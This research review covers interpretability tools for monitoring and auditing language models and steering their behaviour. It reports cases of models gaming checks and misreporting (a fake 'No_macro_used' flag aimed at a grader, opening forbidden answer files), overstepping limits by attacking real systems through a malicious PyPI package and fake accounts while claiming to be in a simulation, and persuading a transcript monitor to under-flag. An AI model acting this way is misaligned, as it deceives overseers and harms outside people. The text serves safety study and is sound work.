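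Raising the threshold also reduces false alarms, but it can make a monitor miss hazards, as Olickel (2026) shows in *Models watching models*. Hrishi Olickel, of the software company Southbridge AI, ran a fast classifier called Jev on 220,297 real tool calls by agents. Jev scores each call between 0 and 1, and a threshold of 0.5 flagged 3,814 calls (1.73%), including some commands in which an agent edited its own plan or success criteria. A threshold of 0.7 would have flagged only 293 calls but missed at least six of the hazards that Olickel's review had identified, which scored between 0.52 and 0.68. Olickel considers Jev useful for sorting tool calls but would not trust it to secure an agent.

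Even at the lower threshold's flag rate of 1.73% per call, a 50-call session would have about a 58% chance of at least one flag if the flags were independent. An operator who stopped an agent at every flag would therefore interrupt a lot of ordinary work.

Snowflake is also interested in fast classifiers of this kind and cites 98.2% accuracy for them, but accuracy is not very informative when dangerous calls are rare.

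### Monitors that turn activations into text

Booth reports in the TIME article *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that Anthropic also uses probes as guardrails that flag possible trouble before an answer reaches the user. Anthropic has started to use a more open-ended method as well. In a December 2026 update on its priorities, Jack Lindsey of the company's interpretability team wrote that Anthropic now runs monitors in production based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Natural language autoencoders are one such tool. The team does not yet consider these monitors reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

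Written descriptions of activations are attractive for monitoring agents because they could mention problems that nobody had thought to train a probe for. But a language model has to write each description, and describing every activation for every user would take far more compute than answering the prompts. This kind of monitor therefore makes most sense after a check that uses less compute has picked out the conversation, and perhaps the tokens, to examine.

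The team's caution carries some weight because it had more reason to overstate the reliability of its own tools than to understate it. A description can also be fluent and wrong. Unlike a probe's score, it has no single threshold that an operator can adjust to reduce false alarms, so a person or another model still has to read it and decide whether it describes a problem.

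## Audits before release and investigations after incidents

A company deciding whether to release a model, or trying to explain something harmful that a model did, can use far more computation on each conversation than a live monitor, because it may be studying only a few hundred transcripts, or just one. An auditor wants to know why the model acted as it did and whether its written reasoning gives the real reason, while a monitor only has to separate bad sessions from harmless ones. The most detailed case reports come from Anthropic and concern its own Claude models.

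### Tools that turn activations into words

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) rebuilds an activation from a paragraph of text, much as an SAE rebuilds one from a list of features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts with three copies of the same language model. One copy, the target model, stays unchanged and supplies the activations, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through.

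Another copy becomes the verbalizer. Its prompt asks for an explanation of a vector and contains a placeholder token. The software replaces the numbers that would normally represent that token with the activation, multiplied by a constant. The verbalizer writes four or five short passages, under 500 tokens in all.

The last copy becomes the reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one under study. It reads the explanation, without the original text or activation, and produces ĥ, an estimate of the original activation h. Training tries to make the two match:

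loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

fraction of variance explained = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. If guessing h̄ every time gives an average error of 0.8 and the NLA gives 0.24, the fraction explained is 1 − 0.24/0.8 = 0.7. A score of 0 means the NLA does no better than guessing the average, and a score of 1 means it reconstructs the activations perfectly.

A fresh copy of the model writes nonsense when given an activation in place of a word, so the researchers first train both copies on a substitute task. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists the features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write that list from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to recover the activation from the list. This training brings the fraction explained to between 0.3 and 0.4.

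The next stage trains both models on the reconstruction error. The reconstructor outputs numbers, so ordinary training can reduce its error. The verbalizer outputs words, and the error signal can't pass smoothly back through a choice of words, so the researchers train it with reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several explanations for each activation, and explanations that lead to lower error get higher rewards. If three explanations lead to errors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, their average is 0.4, so training makes the first two more likely and the last one less likely. A penalty keeps the explanations readable. The finished NLAs explain 0.6 to 0.8 of the variance.

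This procedure doesn't reward an explanation for being true. A wrong detail on the right subject can still help the reconstructor, and one explanation of a passage about Korean history named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. The verbalizer is a complete language model, so unlike a linear probe, it could infer things that the activation doesn't contain and describe them fluently. Its training began with lists in which another model guessed what a language model must be "thinking about", so its explanations will tend to read like accounts of thoughts whether or not they are.

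Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often explanations made false claims about the text the target model had read. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

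They also checked whether the verbalizer was passing information to the reconstructor in a hidden code. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their parts or translating them into French only slightly reduced the fraction explained, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

These checks work because anyone can compare the claims with the text. Auditors usually care about claims that no text can confirm, such as that the model suspects it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use explanations to suggest hypotheses and look for confirmation elsewhere.

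Tools that return single words leave less room for invented claims. The template lens, or T-lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes just before a given word in a large body of text. The Jacobian lens addresses a weakness of the logit lens, which assumes that the middle layers use the same coordinates as the last one. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output number changes when each input number rises slightly. If raising one input by 0.01 raises an output by 0.03, the entry is 3. The lens averages these tables over many token positions to estimate how a middle layer's activation affects later layers, then uses the average to translate the activation into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, reported in October that very noisy tables from some positions corrupt the average. Their J++ lens sorts the activations at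 each layer into clusters, fits a separate Jacobian to each cluster, and learns how to weight these Jacobians, mostly by discarding those from clusters that give poor readings. It also improves how the tables are computed and filters out spurious words. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original. It is still a single linear map per layer, so it can replace the original directly.

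### Recognising a test

A safety test is informative only if the model behaves in it as it would in ordinary use. One Anthropic test measures whether a model resorts to blackmail after learning that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer, and its reasoning never mentioned a test. However, the NLA explanations for that transcript included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." If the model declined because it suspected a trap, the result is weaker evidence of how it would treat a real engineer.

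A model's recognition that it is being tested, called evaluation awareness, has become a standard concern in testing. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) examined whether models working as simulated research assistants would sabotage safety research and whether they could tell evaluation from deployment. Anthropic released another model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected partners in April 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that this model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural suite. It did so more often in scenarios about resisting shutdown or working with a high degree of autonomy, where a misleading result would matter most.

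Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured Opus 4.6's unstated awareness of being tested on 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities. They took 50 random tokens from the model's response in each transcript, generated an NLA explanation for each token, and had another language model mark any explanation that referred to a test or benchmark. They counted a transcript as aware if at least one explanation was marked. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the language model on 97% of them.

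Measured awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those the model never mentioned a test in its text. Stated awareness exceeded 5% only on the blackmail evaluation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports measured awareness rates of 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1% on ordinary Claude conversations that users had agreed to share.

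The rates are hard to interpret because a single marked token is enough to flag a transcript. If the method wrongly marked one token in 1,000, independently, it would flag 1 − 0.999^50, or about 5%, of transcripts that contained no awareness. By the same calculation, the 26% rate on SWE-bench corresponds to about six marked tokens in 1,000.

As one of their controls, the researchers used 50 transcripts of Anthropic employees' work with Claude Code. The method flagged two of them, both conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers took this 4% as an approximate noise floor, but with only 50 transcripts the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. The high rates on some evaluations look real, but those just over 5% are hard to tell from noise.

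The measure can also miss awareness that is obvious from the transcript. On the blackmail evaluation, it found less awareness than the model had openly stated. The 50 tokens covered only a small part of a response several thousand tokens long, and even the explanations for tokens next to the open statement didn't mention a test.

To check the measure, the researchers tested whether its readings changed when they made the model more or less likely to suspect a test. They built a steering vector from the difference between a prompt saying that the model was being tested and a matched prompt that didn't. Adding the vector raised measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered awareness. In the audit of Opus 4.6, Anthropic had also subtracted the vector at increasing strengths on nine alignment evaluations. The model showed almost no awareness on six of them to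 begin with, and on the other three its measured and stated awareness both fell steadily.

Steering is a weak check on the NLA because the researchers added the vector at every layer, including the one the NLA reads. An NLA that could detect this vector would indicate more awareness after steering even if its readings of ordinary activations were unreliable. Rewriting the prompts avoids this problem. For 11 evaluations, Claude made the users' requests more realistic, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just run the experiment. Measured awareness stayed the same or fell in every case, although several of the differences were within the noise.

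Suppressing a model's awareness of being tested would be most useful to an auditor for checking whether the model then behaves worse. If it does, the ordinary test made the model look safer than it is. The comparison would need a control that steers with a random vector of the same size, since steering every layer might itself make a model behave worse.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the readings to compare evaluations or conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model believes it is in a test. They acknowledge that a linear probe, or asking the model afterwards, might also work. They argue for NLAs because a model that is asked could work out the answer from the whole transcript, and a deceptive model might lie. They plan to include NLA checks for unstated awareness in future audits before release.

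### Findings from pre-release audits

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the model answered in Russian after a prompt that mentioned vodka. The word did not seem to cause the switch, because the NLA explanations referred to Russian before it appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In five such transcripts, each with a different language, the explanations mentioned the language of the eventual answer well before the model used it, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero.

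The model seemed to treat users as foreigners whose "real" language it had to guess. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in its original language, and they later found such examples. This is the most convincing of the audit cases because the training data is evidence independent of the NLA. The faulty examples also give a developer something specific to fix.

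Opus 4.6 also sometimes ignored the results of its tools. The auditors gave it an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and rigged a code tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. It is impossible to tell from the transcript alone whether the model was being deceptive or had simply relied on its own calculation.

The NLA explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and later went back to that answer. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that it had registered the mismatch but had not planned to mislead. They checked this account with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributes to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem, and it later outweighed a feature for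 the tool's 92. This supports the account, although the graph relies on the same model's activations. Someone running an agent could have caught the error with a few lines of code comparing the reported answer with the tool's output, but the internals helped explain why it happened.

In one case from Anthropic's audit of Mythos Preview, the model was told not to use macros (shortcuts that expand into longer code). It used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used", set to true. The NLA explanations described the variable as a way to mislead a supposed grader, which the model's written output never mentioned. A reviewer who compared the variable with the code would have found the false claim without the explanations, but they added a possible motive.

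The researchers used a toy problem with Opus 4.6 to test whether such readings matter to a model's choices. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA explanation of the formula and ran both versions through the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the two results to the model's activations at one token made odd answers more common than adding a random vector did. This is evidence that the explanations had captured something that influenced the choice of number. But the result was sensitive to small changes in the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. The test also used a different model from the macro case, where the supposed motive remains a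 plausible reading.

### Four cybersecurity incidents

In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, where a model has to break into a simulated system and retrieve a piece of secret data. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a faulty setup had left them connected.

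Anthropic found the incidents by searching text. In its largest search, software scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the software flagged. Anthropic examined activations only after it knew which transcripts to study.

The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5. The model read that one of its simulated targets would regularly install a Python package that nobody had yet registered. After many attempts, it registered an email account and published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database.

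Throughout this, Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic had largely taken such statements at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. The September assessment examined whether the model had good grounds for the claim and whether its activations were consistent with it. The table gives the main results on Mythos 5. In an edited replay, researchers change something in the transcript and restart the model from a point in it.

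| Method | Measure | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copies of the model read each tool output alone | Outputs judged to come from a real system | 79% | 1.1% in the model's reasoning during the incident |
| Edited replay before the model committed to the upload | Reasoning mentions that the target may be real | 88% with added evidence that it was real | About 11% without |
| The same replay | Model acts outside the exercise | About 45% with the evidence | About 45% without |
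| Follow-up questions | Model admits possible real harm | 27% when told that the answer was private | 13% otherwise |
| T-lens | Tokens with raised scores for words such as "perhaps", in sentences calling the environment simulated | 11.6% | 8.2% in a matched control |
| NLA | Actions that the model called simulated while an explanation called something real | 19% (44 of 234) | None given |

The methods that didn't need access to activations gave the clearest results. Copies of the same model could usually recognise the evidence as real, but the model in the incident explained it away. Adding evidence changed what the model wrote but not its actions. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the live internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, and even then, in 22% of the replays, it looked for a simulated route instead.

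The activation results are smaller and harder to interpret. Anthropic calls them inconclusive on their own, though they weakly suggest that the model had doubts it did not write down. The T-lens difference is 3.4 percentage points. The NLA figure needs a comparison with runs in a simulated environment, because the word "real" in an explanation may only mean that something works. One published example describes a "real Stripe Checkout page" that had just loaded, which could mean a working payment page as easily as one on the live internet.

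Anthropic also applied NLAs to 2,430 answers in which the model had said that its environment was simulated and its actions harmless. In 103 of them (4%), the NLA explanations repeatedly described the model as rationalising, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic notes that this may be harmless, because the model was writing an argument that it could continue and the explanations may have just described that text.

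In a second incident, the test environment automatically shut down an internal research model's target machine. The model went looking for its target and broke into an unrelated system. The NLA explanations pointed to rationalisation at one moment, after the model had established that its internet access was real and while it was finding reasons to carry on. Anthropic then asked the model whether it would continue if it knew that its target was real. In 210 answers it said that it would not but continued with the task anyway, and the explanations showed a stable sign of rationalisation in 10 of them.

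Anthropic looked for the same sign of rationalisation in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped, and found none. Those answers are the right control, but there may have been too few of them. The model said it would not proceed in 225 answers but continued in 210 of them, which leaves 15. If those 15 were the control, and rationalisation were just as common among them, there would be a 48% chance of finding no cases.

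Edited replays clearly explained a third incident, involving Claude Opus 4.7, without the use of activations. The model had attacked a real company whose name was nearly identical to its fictional target's. It acted against the company's site in about 69% of replays. Adding a registration record showing that the business had existed for years barely changed this rate (67%), but a notice on the site that access was not permitted lowered it to 23%, and an explicit prohibition from the operator lowered it to 0%. The model had recognised that the company was real but assumed it had permission to attack.

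The assessment led Anthropic to withdraw its earlier account of what the models believed. Anthropic also added tests based on the incidents to its pre-release audits, including an exercise with no solution inside the permitted systems, and strengthened its monitoring. It gave METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, access to transcripts and staff for a separate investigation. A company with no access to activations could have made nearly all of these changes, since they follow mainly from what the models did.

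Anthropic also concluded that it had made a mistake in training Mythos 5. It had trained two versions, one of them partly on tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure instead of getting round a legitimate obstacle. The two differed only slightly in audits, within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found the version without these tasks more usable, so Anthropic released that one. In later tests, training with more such tasks reduced biased reasoning. The original audits had missed the problem partly because they never included an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. Tools that read activations would not have closed that gap, since they can only be applied to situations that somebody thought to test.

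The incidents show why an investigator may want evidence other than a model's own account. One of Anthropic's monitors, a language model that reads transcripts after the fact, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted Mythos 5's claims about a simulation. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning and left the tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. A probe might also resist such persuasion, but removing the reasoning is simpler and possible for any monitor with access to the tool calls.

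### The UK AISI incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident with Mythos 5. UK AISI's *Incident Report* reports that its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026, during a cyber evaluation that gave agents internet access by design. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions outside the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it.

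Anthropic replayed that run from a point before the attack. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. The gap suggests that the problem lay in the model as well as in the test's permissive setup.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied the same incident for AISI by building simulated versions of the evaluation and examining what the model did, what it wrote and how it answered questions. They found that Mythos 5 often described its targets as simulated, giving invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about the PyPI incident with the help of NLAs and the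 T-lens, which suggests that those tools added little to the central finding.

The two investigations found different effects of clear evidence on the model's restraint. In Anthropic's PyPI replays, one explicit line about the live internet stopped the original plan. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the attack rate did not fall when AISI repeatedly edited the model's summary of its earlier work to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The difference may come from the wording, from where the evidence appeared, or from signs in AISI's replicas that they were not real.

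According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise the test. A measure of evaluation awareness might help settle such disputes.

A model that recognises a test might behave well because it suspects that somebody is watching, or attack because it considers its victims fictional, so counting signs of awareness would not be enough. In Anthropic's simulated version of the capture-the-flag exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took such actions only after writing that the environment was simulated. Rerunning the exercise with awareness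 suppressed in the newer models would be more informative. They should attack more often if recognising the test explains their restraint, and stay at least as restrained if training explains it.

### A planted flaw

These case reports can't show how often such methods work, because companies choose which cases to publish and rarely publish audits in which the explanations didn't help. Three successes would be impressive out of four attempts, but much less so out of a hundred. Auditors of a real model also have no known answer to check their explanations against. The malformed training data behind the Russian answers was unusually good confirmation, but no similar record exists of what Mythos 5 believed about its surroundings.

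A test with a planted flaw addresses both problems, since the researchers know the answer and can count every attempt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic researchers had trained to behave badly. Its training included documents about a fictional Oxford study, which claimed that reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, share 52 odd preferences, such as liking chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and hide that it was doing so.

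The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it did not know about the original experiment. Depending on the run, it could talk to the flawed model, search that model's training data, or use an SAE or an NLA. The SAE and NLA had been trained only on generic text, without the fictional documents. An audit succeeded if its report established that the model knew it was exploiting known biases in reward models, not just that it liked chocolate. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports, using a rubric that the researchers had adjusted until it matched their own judgements on 22 of them.

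According to Anthropic, auditors with an NLA but no access to the training data succeeded in 12 to 15% of runs. Without an NLA they succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. A typical successful auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, applied the NLA to its response, and found explanations that mentioned known reward-model biases. The SAE had features for individual preferences, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the underlying idea. NLAs mainly helped auditors connect a strange behaviour to its cause, and did not significantly increase the number of strange behaviours they found.

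The improvement is large, but about six in seven audits with an NLA still failed. At a 13% success rate, ten independent audits would have a 75% chance of at least one success, compared with about 26% at a 3% rate. Running many audits is therefore practical when computing is cheap. But an auditor of a real model would then have ten conflicting reports and no grader who knew which was right.

Access to training data sometimes mattered more than the NLA. When the auditors could search only the pretraining data, which contained the fictional documents, they found them almost immediately by searching for "reward model", and the NLA did not help. When they could also search the data from later training, they did worse, because they tended to assume wrongly that the flaw came from there. In that case, an NLA did raise their success rate. An outside auditor seldom has any of this data, and a company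 may have far too much of it to search without a good hypothesis.

The result also depended on which layer the NLA read. The researchers trained it on a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work on the same flawed model had located a feature for reward-model bias. When they trained NLAs on a layer two-thirds of the way through, the depth they used for their main quantitative tests, the explanations often mentioned particular preferences but not the reward-model bias behind them. An auditor of a real model would have to choose the layer without knowing what to look for.

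## Changing a model's behaviour with internal signals

When a monitor or an audit finds a fault, the least invasive fixes act while the model runs, without changing its weights. More invasive fixes change how the model trains. These can remove the fault permanently but may damage other abilities, and perhaps the monitor that found the fault. Every fix also has ordinary alternatives, such as a better prompt, cleaner training data or more fine-tuning.

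### Steering and re-checking at run time

Steering needs only a vector and a strength, and persona vectors are a convenient way to get the vector. Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme introduced them in 2025. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an online textbook, the method starts from a plain description of a trait, such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Software then builds the vector from a difference of averages, as is usual for steering, and uses the layer where the vector has the strongest effect.

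*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tested vectors for sycophancy and hallucination on three open models with 7 to 14 billion weights. Subtracting a trait's vector at run time reduced the score for that trait to below 6% on every model. Coherence stayed above 89%, except on Llama, where it fell to 40% at the highest steering strength for hallucination. However, the models scored only 4 to 34% before steering, so the test doesn't show that steering can correct a model that has strongly learned a bad trait.

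Prompting, the obvious alternative to steering, beat every steering method in AxBench. *Mind the coherence gap* reached a similar conclusion about Autosteer, Goodfire's automatic feature-steering tool, after testing it on ten goals with two Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. Steering may also get harder as models grow. In a small test described in *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, the range of usable steering strengths shrank with model size. That test steered models against plain facts, which its author thinks may do more harm than steering against a vague belief.

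In *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire used probes to decide when Gemma 3 12B should recheck a claim in a long factual answer. One probe marks each factual claim as the model writes, and another estimates the probability that the model made it up. If the estimate is above 0.7, the system shows the model the claim in a separate context and asks whether to maintain, retract or correct it. The system can then insert the correction into the answer, and the model continues from there.

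This removed roughly 31% of hallucinations, as judged by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, without changing the model's weights. Answers in the data used to build the probes contained about 65 checkable claims each, 15 of them unsupported, so a cut of that size would remove four or five unsupported claims per answer.

Training the model to write better corrections, and choosing the best of 32 attempts at each one, raised the reduction in hallucinations to 58%. Out of every 100 hallucinations, 10 disappeared because the trained model invented less, and 13 because corrections resolved them. Another 35 never appeared because the model made fewer mistakes in the rest of the answer after reading its own corrections. Some of this was caution, since answers with inserted corrections made 7% fewer claims.

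The probes still missed 44% of the hallucinations, and about one in seven of their flags was wrong. The trained model also mishandled 42% of the hallucinations that the probes caught. Gemini supplied both the labels for the probes and the final grades, so the evaluation could miss errors common to the labels and the grades.

Training did little damage to the model's other abilities. The trained model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 69.2% to 67.2%, and its scores on nine other benchmarks moved by a point or less. In rare cases, repeated insertions made an answer incoherent. Prasad and colleagues did not compare their method with asking Gemma to re-check every claim, or letting it search the web, without any probe. They did ask Gemma to rate its own corrections from 1 to 10, but choosing among 256 candidates by those ratings gave nearly 15 percentage points fewer successful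 corrections than choosing with the probes.

### Tracing a bad answer to a feature

Steering and re-checking address unwanted behaviour without finding its cause. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) looked for the features that cause it. They first studied an OpenAI model that researchers had fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information. The model had also started to misbehave on unrelated subjects, a side effect known as emergent misalignment.

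Dupre la Tour and Mossing took prompts that the model sometimes answered well and sometimes badly, and collected 35 pairs of answers. For every SAE feature, they then estimated how much less likely an answer would become if the feature were at its average level:

δ = −(g·d) × ((h − h̄)·d)

Here d is the feature's direction, h is the activation at one token of the prompt, and h̄ is the average activation. The gradient g is the rate at which the loss changes as h changes, and the loss is lower for more likely answers. Suppose a feature's value is 3, its average is 1, and each extra unit lowers the loss on the bad answer by 0.5. Then δ = −(−0.5) × (3 − 1) = 1, so returning the feature to its average would raise the loss by about 1 and make the bad answer about 2.7 times less likely. If each extra unit raises the loss on the good answer by 0.1, δ for that answer is −0.2. The difference is 1.2,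 so the feature is a possible cause of the bad answer.

The researchers averaged this difference over tokens and pairs and kept the top 100 features. Like attribution patching, the formula is an approximation that avoids a separate run for each of about two million features. It is less accurate if the gradient changes between 1 and 3.

Many of the top features were close to words such as "fraudulent" and "immoral". To check them, the researchers steered the faulty model against each feature and a well-behaved model towards it, and GPT-5 graded the answers. Compared with features chosen because they differed most between the two models, more of these features changed behaviour, and their average effect was larger. The new method also doesn't need a second model, so developers can use it when they have no clean version to compare against.

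The second model studied sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. The top feature was the same one, which the researchers call "provocative" because it responds to heated political argument. Steering towards it raised misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%. By contrast, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines features that weakened most after fine-tuning on bad advice. Several of these related to being a helpful assistant, and steering experiments linked them to good behaviour.

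None of this is a finished repair. Dupre la Tour and Mossing did not measure how steering against the provocative feature affects the model's other abilities, or compare it with an ordinary fix. For emergent misalignment, the ordinary fix is to fine-tune on a few hundred harmless examples, which is enough to restore good behaviour without anyone knowing which features are involved. Attribution looks more useful when a developer can tell good answers from bad ones but doesn't know what they have in common.

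### Preventing a trait during training

Persona vectors can also help prevent faults. A developer can use one to screen training data, scoring each example by how far its activations lie along the vector and removing the highest-scoring examples. In another method, called preventative steering, the developer adds the vector for an unwanted trait to the model's activations during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. The reasoning is that if the vector already supplies the trait, the training examples push the weights less towards it.

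Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, tried the method while teaching a model new facts and looked for side effects on harmless data. According to Tang and colleagues, Chen and Arditi favoured the method because it preserved MMLU scores, but did not check whether the model still refused harmful requests. To check this, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned the three models on data full of sycophancy or hallucination, which raised the trait scores to between 89% and 100%. They then repeated the training with preventative steering at increasing strengths. The table gives the results at the highest strength. Attack success is the share of harmful requests in the HarmBench test that the model complied with.

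| Model | Sycophancy after steering | Hallucination after steering | Attack success, hallucination data: unsteered | Attack success, hallucination data: steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.8% | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.9% | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.4% | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

Preventative steering only partly prevented the traits. It had a much larger effect on refusals, which it was not meant to change. This effect was an improvement, probably because training on the hallucination data had weakened refusals and steering undid some of that. With sycophancy, the effect on refusals was small and varied in direction between tests. On Llama, attack success rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while compliance with the unsafe prompts in another test fell. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points as steering strength increased, so a developer who checked only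 MMLU would have missed these effects. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

The closest ordinary fix is inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt asks for the bad trait and the developer removes that instruction afterwards. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in nine setups where the data taught a wanted and an unwanted trait together, such as answering in French and giving harmful advice. On average, both were among the best existing methods, and neither was clearly better.

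Inoculation prompting did poorly in three setups where a prompt couldn't bring out the trait, such as when the model refused to write hate speech. Preventative steering worked in two of these. Inoculation prompting also tended to leave the trait dormant, so a prompt resembling the original instruction could revive it. Similarly, *Preventative steering has advantages over inoculation* found that preventative steering left less sycophancy when the researchers put the inoculation prompt back. Riché and colleagues did better on average with their own method, which supplies the trait through a removable set of added weights, but the uncertainty is too wide to show by how much.

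Screening data works only if the trait is visible in individual examples. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, a Goodfire study by Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), examines a case where it isn't. The open model OLMo 3 becomes more sycophantic during direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. A language model judge found sycophancy in under 1% of the data, and more of it in the worse answers than in the better ones. Removing the 30,000 pairs that most activated a sycophancy vector lowered sycophancy only slightly. Filtering, inoculation prompting and penalties on individual examples all reduced ability along with sycophancy, much as a lower learning rate would.

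Fel and colleagues instead penalised the model for basing its preference on the sycophancy direction v:

penalty = λ × ((∇s·v) × (h·v))²

The score s is how strongly the model prefers the better answer. The penalty depends on how much s changes for a small move along v, multiplied by how far along v the activation h already lies. If s rises by 0.5 per unit and h lies 2 units along v, the product is 1 and the penalty is λ. Training can lower the penalty by making s insensitive to v, even if the model can still recognise flattery. The penalty kept sycophancy close to its level before DPO while preserving most of the gains on ordinary benchmarks, and it also worked on models of 13 and 32 billion weights. Preventative steering with the same vector gave a moderate improvement. In this case at least, a method that used internals beat the ordinary fixes tested.

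### Probes as rewards

A probe's score can also serve as a reward or penalty in reinforcement learning, which is useful when judging each answer would otherwise be expensive. Prasad and colleagues estimated that grading 300 training steps with Gemini and web search would have cost about $344,000, while their probes did it for about $3,800. The probes scored the corrections using activations from a frozen copy of the original model, so changes in the trained model's activations could not affect the score for a given text.

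Fel and colleagues tested probe-based penalties on a task where Qwen3.5-9B could cheat. The model had to combine numbers to reach a target, and the prompt told it not to open a file containing the target. A correct answer on the first attempt earned 1 point. The researchers standardised each attempt's probe score within its group and subtracted up to 0.4 times the standardised score. An attempt with a probe score 1.5 standard deviations above its group's average could therefore drop from 1 point to 0.4.

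Without a penalty, the share of attempts that opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. With any of the probe-based penalties, it fell to almost zero, and the model solved 96 to 98% of the problems honestly. The improvement carried over to chess puzzles, which were not in the training. The original model opened a forbidden solution file in 30% of chess games, the model trained without a penalty in 99%, and the penalised models in at most 0.4%.

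The ordinary fix in this comparison, discarding the attempts that opened the file, worked in only one of three runs. Because code can detect that the file was opened, subtracting points for opening it would have been a fairer baseline, but Fel and colleagues didn't test that. The task was also easy to solve honestly, because the target was always the lowest number in a range given in the prompt.

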